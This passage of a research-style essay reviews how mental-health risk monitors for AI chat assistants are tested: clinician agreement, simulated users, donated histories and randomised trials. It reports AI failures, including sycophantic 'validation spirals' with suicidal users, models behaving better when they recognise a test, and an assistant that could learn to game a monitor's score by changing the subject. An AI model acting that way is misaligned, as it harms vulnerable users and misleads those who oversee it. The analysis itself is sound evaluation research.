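Part of the difference between the two studies probably comes from what the clinicians had to judge. Clinicians can agree more easily on whether a reply includes a crisis line than on whether it is good. In DistressBench, the clinicians' kappa was 0.77 for practical resources but 0.33 for whether the reply recognised the user's distress. Rein and colleagues traced the low figure to their instructions, which didn't say whether a reply had to name the distress or could just act on it. Clearer instructions would fix that kind of disagreement, but probably not disagreement between clinicians with different philosophies.

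*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models, in 125 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning setting, on conversations with the same 200 simulated patients. The patients' problems included suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse, though 40 patients had none of these. GPT-4o graded the conversations. On 151 transcripts that clinicians also rated, GPT-4o matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, while pairs of clinicians matched each other on 89.4%.

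These are raw percentages, so they have the same weakness as the 95% in the example. GPT-4o matched the clinicians on every item about clinical judgement, but the models scored an average of 99.8 out of 100 on those items. If the rated transcripts were similar, a judge that gave every model a perfect score would have done almost as well. The ratings of the severity of the patient's suicide risk are more relevant to a monitor because they concern the user, not the reply. On those ratings, GPT-4o matched the consensus 77.5% of the time, while pairs of clinicians agreed 65.7% of the time.

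K-Bench can show which models ask the questions needed to understand a risk. Scores on this ranged from 22 to 93, while almost every model did well at supportive conversation. The researchers keep the test cases private so that developers can't train models on them.

### Labels for single turns

A company needs reference labels for individual turns to measure whether a monitor raised its alarm at the right moment. Rein and colleagues tried to collect such labels for the assistant's side of DistressBench. Three clinicians rated 492 replies as safe, ambiguous or unsafe, and separately decided whether each was fit to send. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was about 0.03 for safety and 0.05 for fitness to send. The same clinicians reached a kappa of 0.64 on the same conversations when they checked the final reply against a list of specific criteria.

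Each clinician probably had to choose their own standard for "safe". For example, a reply that only sympathises may be fine as a first response but dangerous if nothing follows it. Kappa would also be close to zero if nearly every reply was safe, so the result doesn't prove that the clinicians were guessing. Rein and colleagues were still right to discard the labels, but without them DistressBench can't show at which turn a model began to go wrong. The clinicians who labelled CRADLE-Dialogue had the more concrete task of finding the turn where a crisis appeared.

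Rein and colleagues also compared two rules for scoring a whole conversation. One gives credit only for the final reply, and the other gives credit for anything the model said during the conversation. On 1,500 criteria from 41 conversations, kappa between the model judges and the clinicians was 0.81 when only the final reply counted and 0.61 when earlier replies counted too. Rein and colleagues acknowledge that the difference is less informative than it looks, because they had told the clinicians to grade the final reply.

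The choice of rule still matters, since counting earlier replies changed 13.5% of the verdicts, nearly always in the model's favour. Rein and colleagues judged only the final reply because that is what the user ends up with, but someone who received a crisis number two messages earlier can still scroll up to it. Neither rule measures whether the conversation was getting better or worse.

DistressBench can show what a model's response to a particular crisis leaves out, in much more detail than a single safety score. It is poorly suited to measuring slow decline, because 416 of its 419 multi-turn conversations have exactly three user messages, all written in advance.

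### Searching for failures

Checklists work for failures that someone has already thought of. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) started instead from 18 reported cases in which a chatbot had contributed to addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis or suicide. GPT-5 wrote five variations of each case for each of 24 combinations of age, gender and income, making 2,160 scenarios. It then wrote the user's messages, following clinical models of how each condition progresses. In one addiction scenario, a child called Mia first talks about her puppy, later calls the assistant her secret best friend, and ends up threatening to smash her iPad if it doesn't come back.

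Four models replied to these messages, and GPT-5-mini rated whether each reply made further harm more or less likely. It rated 37% of the replies as making harm more likely. Even the best model, GPT-5, did worse with early distress. Its replies helped 76% of the time in the first stage and 93% in the fourth.

If this is right, models do badly at the point where noticing would be most useful. But the judge was given a description of each scenario that included the expected harm, and it wasn't given the earlier conversation. It may therefore have marked down friendly replies to Mia that a clinician reading along would have accepted. The user's messages were also fixed, so Mia got worse whatever the model said. The study can show which situations models handle badly, but not that their replies cause anyone to get worse.

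*TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026) used simulated users whose levels of distress, trust and willingness to confide change with every reply. At each turn, the user takes one of six approaches, such as seeking validation, testing boundaries or revealing a crisis. A tree search, similar to the method Go programs use, explores many versions of the conversation. It returns most often to branches that have led to failures, but keeps trying new ones.

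The researchers used it on three open mental health chatbots, which had given suitable crisis resources in response to 85% to 92% of direct statements about suicide. The search still found 67 paths to failure, compared with 29 for random exploration with the same computing budget. The most common failure was the *validation spiral*. In one example, a user who feels down says by the fifth turn that everyone would be better off without them, and by the twelfth sees no point in continuing. Each of the chatbot's replies could pass a test for empathy, but they only tell the user that these feelings are painful, understandable or valid.

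TherapyProbe can show that such conversations are possible, but not how often they happen. Some of the 67 may not be failures, because about a quarter of what its failure detector flagged in labelled examples was wrong, and searching for conversations that trigger the detector will also turn up its mistakes. Three practitioners reviewed 12 of the transcripts and agreed on whether there was cause for concern in 10 of them. But all 12 were supposed failures, so, as with the scripted rupture scenarios, the review couldn't show how often harmless conversations would have worried the practitioners.

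### Models testing models

In *How do we understand when AI chatbots fail*, a therapist who writes as epachesky describes this kind of research as "AI talking to AI, then evaluated by AI". The therapist counted only ten clinicians across three tests, and none in one of them, SIM-VAIL. That count is out of date, because the current version of SIM-VAIL used 27 clinicians.

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 played users with vulnerabilities such as mania, psychosis or depression, and tried to provoke unsafe replies from nine chatbots in 810 conversations. The model judge's ratings of individual exchanges correlated slightly better with a clinician's (0.49) than two clinicians' ratings did with each other (0.41). VERA-MH and DistressBench found much the same, so using a model as the grader is not the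 main weakness of these tests. However, the clinicians' uncertainty about what a good reply is carries over to the grader's ratings.

The simulated users are a bigger problem. Clinicians in SIM-VAIL rated the exchanges 4.15 out of 5 for realism on average and found only 1% clearly artificial. Clinicians in VERA-MH gave the simulated users 3.43 for how they came across as people with mental health problems and 2.89 for how they communicated, and noted that the simulated users repeated themselves. SIM-VAIL's clinicians rated single exchanges, where repetition is hard to see, while VERA-MH's read whole conversations. Simulated users may therefore become less convincing as a conversation gets longer, which would be a serious problem for testing slow decline.

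Simulated users may also be too open. Bentley and colleagues told each one to disclose little, a moderate amount or a lot. Clinicians' ratings of disclosure matched these instructions 36.5% of the time, barely more than the one third expected from random guessing. A test meant to include guarded users, who are the hardest for a monitor to assess, may therefore contain few of them.

Other checks on realism have gaps too. Vowels and colleagues found that their simulated patients' language overlapped substantially with that of real people in 50 conversations with a chatbot. But none of those people were at risk, so the comparison doesn't cover simulated patients who are suicidal. In a study by Li and colleagues, 30 mental health professionals and trainees interviewed patients simulated by SimAI and rated them as more authentic than patients from rival simulators. But a simulated patient can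 seem authentic to a clinician without reacting to a chatbot as a real patient would.

Real people also do things that a simulator is unlikely to invent. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) examined 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot. Most of the researchers work for the company that makes Ash. One user had explained a private code in which shapes stood for things like suicidal thoughts and colours for how close the user was to acting. When the user later wrote only in the code, Ash's separate safety classifier didn't flag the messages.

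The tests are also much shorter than the conversations that have harmed people. A turn in the table is one user message and the reply to it.

| Conversations | Length |
|---|---|
| DistressBench, multi-turn conversations | Nearly always 3 turns |
| SIM-VAIL | Up to 10 turns |
| Scenarios based on the 18 cases | About 18 turns on average |
| VERA-MH and K-Bench | Up to 20 turns |
| DistressBench, additional long conversations | About 40 turns |
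| Logs of the 19 harmed users | About 10,000 turns per person on average |

The last figure falls to about 7,500 without the heaviest user, which is still hundreds of times the length of most of the tests. In DistressBench's additional conversations, people deliberately tried to provoke one small Gemini model over about 40 turns, and 18 of the 20 conversations contained a violation, most often sycophancy. These results suggest what longer tests can find, but there is no comparison with shorter attempts, so the length may not have caused the violations.

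A model may also behave better than usual because it recognises a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), on work at Britain's AI Security Institute, warns that this could make test results a poor guide to behaviour in real use. The institute counts how often models mention a test in their reasoning or replies, and measures whether they can tell test transcripts from real ones when asked. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no conversation in which a chatbot recognised that it was part of an audit. But a chatbot can recognise a test without mentioning it, so they would have learned more by also asking the models to tell simulated conversations from real ones. Nobody seems to have measured how much recognising a test changes a model's replies to distressed users.

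Despite these problems, staged tests have advantages over real conversations. Nobody gets hurt when a model fails, so a company can test the worst situations before release. It can also repeat the same situation with another model, or change one reply and see what follows. Weilnhammer and colleagues ran every simulation three times with similar results, and found that intervening early in an escalation reduced the risk. Testing that on people in crisis would have meant giving some of them replies the researchers expected to be worse. Failing a staged test is good evidence that an assistant isn't ready, but passing one is much weaker evidence of readiness, particularly for harm that takes weeks to develop.

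### A minimum protocol

Before relying on a monitor, a company should test it on cases that nobody used to build or adjust it. All of one person's conversations should be either in the test or out of it, because otherwise the monitor may do well just by recognising how that person writes. Keeping the cases private also helps, which is why DistressBench withholds half of its cases.

At least three clinicians, from more than one employer, should label each case without seeing the monitor's output. The company should publish how often the clinicians disagreed and about what, along with the counts behind any kappa. Jafari and colleagues recommend keeping such disagreements in the data instead of averaging them away. Cases that divide clinicians are also useful for testing the monitor, which is probably overconfident if it labels them with certainty.

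Some of the conversations should run to hundreds of turns over several weeks. Simulated users cannot yet keep that up convincingly, so for now these conversations will have to come from volunteers or from people who donate their logs, as the 19 harmed users did.

The company also needs a random sample of ordinary conversations, because staged tests contain too many crises for it to measure how often a monitor is wrong in everyday use. Stamatis and colleagues had clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations with Ash, without knowing what the model judge had decided. The clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. The judge flagged all six and five others, so its specificity was 99.2%, but only 55% of its alarms were correct. Six cases are too few to measure sensitivity, which could be as low as 54%, so the company would need the staged or donated cases for that.

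Showing that a monitor rarely raises false alarms takes a large sample. If it raises none in n ordinary conversations, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a company would need about 3,000 ordinary conversations with no false alarms. Even a sample that large might include only a few crime novelists, nurses asking about overdoses or people writing in less common dialects, so the company should collect extra conversations from each of these groups and report their false alarms separately.

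## Validating against what happens to people

A monitor's output can match the judgements of a panel of clinicians and still fail to predict what will happen to users, because clinicians often fail to predict it too. Vowels and colleagues cite research in which clinicians predicted later suicide attempts better than chance but missed many and raised many false alarms. No available method predicts an individual's suicidal behaviour precisely enough.

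Transcripts also don't fully show a person's state of mind. Morrin points out that people in very different states of mind can write similar messages, and that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. A clinician and a monitor reading the same reassuring messages can both miss the risk, and a study that measures only their agreement would count this as a success.

A monitor therefore has to pass two more tests. Its scores must have *predictive validity*, meaning they forecast what later happens to the person, and acting on its alarms must help. A monitor could forecast every decline three weeks ahead and still be useless if nothing the assistant does in that time makes a difference.

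### Donated conversations

The quickest way to test forecasts is to use past conversations. Morrin proposes that clinicians report cases where they suspect a chatbot played a part in a patient's illness, and invite the patient to donate the transcripts. With consent, researchers would link these to health records, which show hospital admissions, detention under mental health law, changes of medication and self-harm. They would store names separately from the data and strictly limit access.

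Because messages have dates, researchers could run a monitor on someone's history one day at a time to see whether it raised an alarm before the hospital admission, and how long before. As with the logs of the 19 harmed users, they would also need conversations from similar people who stayed well. People who have died can't donate their histories, and people who still believe their delusions may see no reason to.

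In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) collected 187,093 conversations donated by 766 people from the general population of the US, the UK and Canada. The donors also filled in the PHQ-8, an eight-question survey about depression. The 195 people with at least moderate symptoms held a larger share of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. than the others did (14.2% compared with 9.7%), and a larger share were about mental health (5.7% compared with 3.1%).

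These differences hardly helped to identify individuals. Given one donor with at least moderate symptoms and one without, the best language-based model scored the donor with symptoms higher only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At its default threshold, it found 49% of the donors with such symptoms, and 34% of its flags were correct, compared with 25% for random flags. Sehgal and colleagues conclude that the signal is too weak to justify silently screening people's private histories.

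Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026) got much better results with Ash, the mental health chatbot. In *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, they trained a language model to estimate users' scores on the PHQ-9, which adds a question about suicidal thoughts and runs from 0 to 27. They tested it on 422 users it had not seen. Given one user at or above the usual threshold of 10 points and one below it, the model ranked the first as more depressed 88% of the time. Ash users talk about their symptoms, while ChatGPT users mostly talk about other things. Sehgal and colleagues' best model also relied on how often people used certain categories of words, a much cruder method. All of the researchers in the Ash study work for the company that makes the chatbot.

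Neither study tested whether a model could predict how people would be doing later. Sehgal and colleagues' donors filled in the questionnaire once, about the previous two weeks. Ash users filled it in before their first conversation, so the model was using their messages to estimate how they had been before they wrote them. A second questionnaire a few months later would have made either study far more informative about deterioration.

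The Ash model would also have difficulty detecting a change in a user. Its estimates were wrong by 4 points on average, and clinicians generally consider a change of 5 points meaningful. If the errors in a user's two estimates were unrelated, the user would have to get worse by about 14 points, half the scale, for the change to count as reliable under the formula used in psychotherapy. The errors probably cancel out to some extent, because the model may make similar errors about the same person each time, but the study did not measure this. Tieleman and colleagues say the model needs testing on changes within individual users before anyone relies on it for alerts.

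### Running the monitor silently

A company can test forecasts more directly by running the monitor on volunteers' conversations without acting on its scores. The company first fixes the monitor and its threshold so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results. The volunteers, including those who stop using the assistant, fill in a questionnaire at the start and every few weeks after that. Neither the assistant nor the people who collect the questionnaires see the monitor's scores. At the end, the company checks whether the volunteers with worse scores went on to get worse.

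Most people who are depressed today will still be depressed next month, so a monitor that only recognises depression can predict who will be depressed without predicting any change. Suppose two users both score 12 on the PHQ-9 in January, and by March one has risen to 18 while the other is still at 12. The monitor's forecast was useful only if it rated the first user as worse off than the second in January or February. The company should therefore compare users who had similar PHQ-9 scores at the start, and check whether adding the monitor's ratings improves a prediction based on their first questionnaire and hours of use.

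There is some evidence that everyday writing can forecast mood. Tieleman and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which the language of people's text messages predicted their depression symptoms the following week. They also cite a model trained on white people's Facebook posts whose estimates correlated with depression scores at 0.39 among white users but only 0.13 among Black users. A company should therefore check its monitor's forecasts separately for different groups of users.

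The company has to act when the monitor detects an emergency, such as a user writing that they have just taken an overdose. It should analyse those users separately, because the help they receive may change what happens to them.

OpenAI has done something similar to silent running in its work with MIT. Phang and colleagues ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them. They compared the results with survey answers from about 400 users who held most of their conversations in English. Users who considered ChatGPT a friend more often wrote messages that the classifiers labelled as affectionate or as seeking support. This suggests that the classifiers detect something real, but the survey asked how people saw ChatGPT, not whether they later got worse.

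The researchers also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for up to three months. For most users, the emotional signals stayed level or declined, but for a small group they rose. OpenAI could not tell whether the model or something else in these users' lives caused the increase. It also could not tell whether these users were getting worse, which repeated questionnaires might have shown.

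### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial by the same collaboration. In the trial, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with harmful consequences.

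The first version of the paper reported that people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who used text, after adjusting for time spent with the chatbot. This adjustment is risky because the voices led people to talk for longer. Six minutes a day was about average with the engaging voice but high for text, so the adjustment compares average voice users with unusually keen text users. If keen users tend to be lonelier for other reasons, the voice will look better than it is. In the revised abstract, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects from any of the assigned conditions.

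In both versions, people who chose to use the chatbot more ended the trial lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers accounted for how they had started. The association was small. Phang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.22 between time spent and change in socialising, so time explained about 5% of the variation. The cause is also unclear, because someone whose relationship ends halfway through the month may both talk to ChatGPT more and become lonelier.

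A rule that treats long hours of use as a warning sign could be right on one service and wrong on another. In *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026) found that people who spent more time with Ash, a mental health app, over four weeks were functioning slightly better at the end, after accounting for how well they were functioning at the start. The number of messages they sent did not predict their functioning. But *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed Character.AI users twice, found that sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being later. The results may differ because people who are getting better keep using a mental health app, while people with little company turn to a companion.

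Phang and colleagues ran the classifiers on the trial's 31,857 conversations and found more emotional signals among people who had been lonely at the start and among those who used ChatGPT most. But the trial doesn't establish whether anything in the text predicted who would get worse. The researchers list as an open question whether any conversation-based measure can be tied to longer-term effects on users.

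The trial also included nobody who used a chatbot as much as Allan Brooks, who averaged about 14 hours a day. Participants averaged just over five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes.

### Later trials

Three other trials randomly assigned people to different ways of using AI and then measured how they were doing. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the activations of a Llama model to produce versions ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial that compared a companion chatbot with word games. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and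 colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants.

| Trial | People | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | Text or voice, and the topic, for 28 days | No significant effects |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | Warm or cold chatbot, for four weeks | No discernible effect on emotional or social health |
| Kirk and colleagues | The same 2,028 | Emotional or political topics | Emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse with emotional topics |
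| Trial in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* | 183 | Companion chatbot or word games, for 21 days | No overall effect on loneliness or relationships |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | Fourteen days or one day without AI assistants | Less loneliness after fourteen days |

Kirk and colleagues' results show why a company shouldn't judge its assistant by users' mood at the end of a chat. The warm versions left people in a better mood than the cold ones, but after a month the groups' emotional health did not differ. People were also sadder to end their conversations with the warm versions. Across the whole trial, 23% of participants came to like the chatbot less while finding it harder to part from. Researchers could only detect this change by measuring the same people repeatedly. The study does not show that this pattern leads to deterioration.

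Zhao and colleagues found that people who gave up AI for two weeks were less lonely, and still were two weeks after they started using it again. While they were without AI, they asked other people for help with tasks they would have given to it, and spent more time with people in person. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI may have expected to become more sociable. But 84.4% of participants used AI mostly for productivity, so if the effect is real, a conversation about spreadsheets can contribute to loneliness without containing anything for a monitor to detect.

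### Randomising the response

None of these trials tested whether acting on alarms helps, and no published trial seems to have done so. In such a trial, the monitor would run for everyone, but the assistant would act on its alarms for only a randomly chosen half of the participants.

Anyone in either group who seems to be in immediate danger should get the crisis response, and an independent committee should be able to stop the trial if one group is doing clearly worse. The trial would then test the response to slow decline, where nobody knows whether intervening helps. Phang and colleagues argue that users should know about any experiment on their emotional well-being and choose to take part. Participants can know that the assistant may check on them without knowing whether it will.

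The company should assign people rather than conversations, because otherwise the same person would get both treatments. It should also count everyone in the group they were assigned to, even if they ignored the assistant's questions or stopped using it.

The trial has to be large because deterioration is uncommon. The number of people needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

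Here p₁ is the share who deteriorate when the assistant doesn't act, and p₂ is the share when it does. The 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the risk of finding an effect that isn't there, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance (its *power*) of detecting an effect of the chosen size. Suppose acting on alarms cuts deterioration from 8%, a typical rate in therapy, to 6%. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.13 ÷ 0.0004, or about 2,550 people per group.

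| Who takes part | Deteriorate without action | Deteriorate with action | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only users with an alarm | 20% | 15% | 900 |
| Users who resemble therapy clients | 8% | 6% | 2,550 |
| The same, with the smaller effect of feedback in therapy trials | 5.4% | 4.6% | 11,600 |
| Ordinary users | 1% | 0.75% | 21,800 |

Even the fall from 8% to 6% is ambitious, because it means preventing a quarter of all deterioration. If the monitor caught only half of the cases, the response would have to work in half of those. These sample sizes also include only people who are still answering questionnaires at the end. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed it. At that rate, a company would have to recruit about 6,600 people per group to finish with 2,550. Kirk and colleagues kept 89% of their participants, which would reduce the number to about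 2,900.

The trial in the first row of the table needs fewer users because the software assigns them to a group only when they have their first alarm. The monitor runs for everyone, but the trial leaves out thousands of users for whom the assistant would never have done anything. The 20% is the share of warnings that were correct in the OQ system, and a chatbot's monitor might do much worse. This design can't show how many people the monitor misses, so the company would still need to follow some users who never had an alarm.

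### How the results can mislead

An effective response makes correct alarms look false. Suppose a monitor raises 100 alarms, and 40 of those users would deteriorate if the assistant did nothing. If the assistant's response prevents half of those cases, only 20 users deteriorate, and the monitor's accuracy appears to be 20% instead of 40%. If the response prevented all 40, every alarm would look false. Retraining the monitor on these outcomes would make it less likely to flag the users who benefit most from a response. The group with silent alarms avoids this problem because the assistant doesn't act on the alarms there.

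People who leave can distort the results even more. Tieleman and colleagues cite evidence that people who are more depressed at the start tend to drop out of app studies early, and that those who don't improve stop filling in the questionnaire sooner. Suppose 80 of the 1,000 people in each group deteriorate, whether or not the assistant acts on alarms. If the assistant's questions annoy 40 of those 80 into leaving, the company will measure deterioration in 40 of the remaining 960, or 4.2%, compared with 8% in the other group, and the useless response will appear to have nearly halved deterioration. The company therefore has to contact people outside the app, and treat a difference in dropout between the groups as a result in itself.

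Questionnaires can change what they measure. Someone who reports their sleep every week may notice that they are sleeping badly and start going to bed earlier. If both groups get the same questions, the comparison is still fair, but the result may not apply to a service that doesn't use questionnaires. The company could test this by questioning a random subset of participants only at the start and the end. Fewer questions would also mean fewer careless answers. In a sample of the Ash data, 7.1% of users gave the same answer to every question, and a language model classified 10.1% of transcripts as contradicting the user's score.

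People also get better or worse for reasons that have nothing to do with the assistant. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), a trial of a chatbot for people going through a breakup, the group without the chatbot kept improving too. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of a well-being app with university students, loneliness fell over the semester in both groups, though faster among those who had the app. The MIT and OpenAI trial had no group without a chatbot, so nobody knows whether ChatGPT or the time of year caused the overall fall in loneliness.

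Alarms make this problem worse because they go off when people are at their lowest. As with drops in alliance ratings, users will usually look better a few weeks later, whatever the assistant did. The same effect can make a monitor's forecasts look better than they are. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, high scores on any of the four measures tended to fall and low scores tended to rise. A program that read no messages could therefore be right more often than chance by predicting decline for everyone who started out happy.

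Finally, a score can stop measuring what it was meant to measure once a company trains a model to improve it. Morrin describes this problem, known as Goodhart's law, in fixed sets of test prompts, and it applies to monitors too. If a company rewards its assistant for keeping the monitor's score low, the assistant may learn to change the subject whenever a user mentions sleep. The score would then fall even though the user slept no better. The company should keep the questionnaires and health records out of training, and repeat the silent test whenever it changes the assistant or the monitor.

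### What would count as failure

The company should decide before it starts which results would make it turn the monitor off, and publish that decision. Otherwise it will be tempted to look through the results for some measure that improved.

The monitor fails as a forecaster if its scores don't improve on predictions made from the first questionnaire and the hours of use alone. It also fails if its warnings come only after people have got worse, or if its forecasts work for most users but not for those who write in a less common dialect. A company could still use such a monitor to study conversations in bulk, but would have no good reason to act on its alarms about individuals.

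A trial with 2,550 people per group can also rule out the 2-point benefit the company had hoped for. If 8% deteriorated in both groups, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 1.5 percentage points in each direction, so only a smaller benefit would still be possible. With 200 people per group, the interval would extend more than 5 points each way, so finding no difference would not rule out even a 5-point benefit.

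The response should also count as a failure if deterioration falls but serious harm rises. Users might report better moods while more of them are hospitalized, perhaps because they have stopped telling the assistant when they are suicidal. Hospital admissions and suicide attempts are too rare for a trial of this size to measure precisely, so the company would have to keep counting them after the trial ended.
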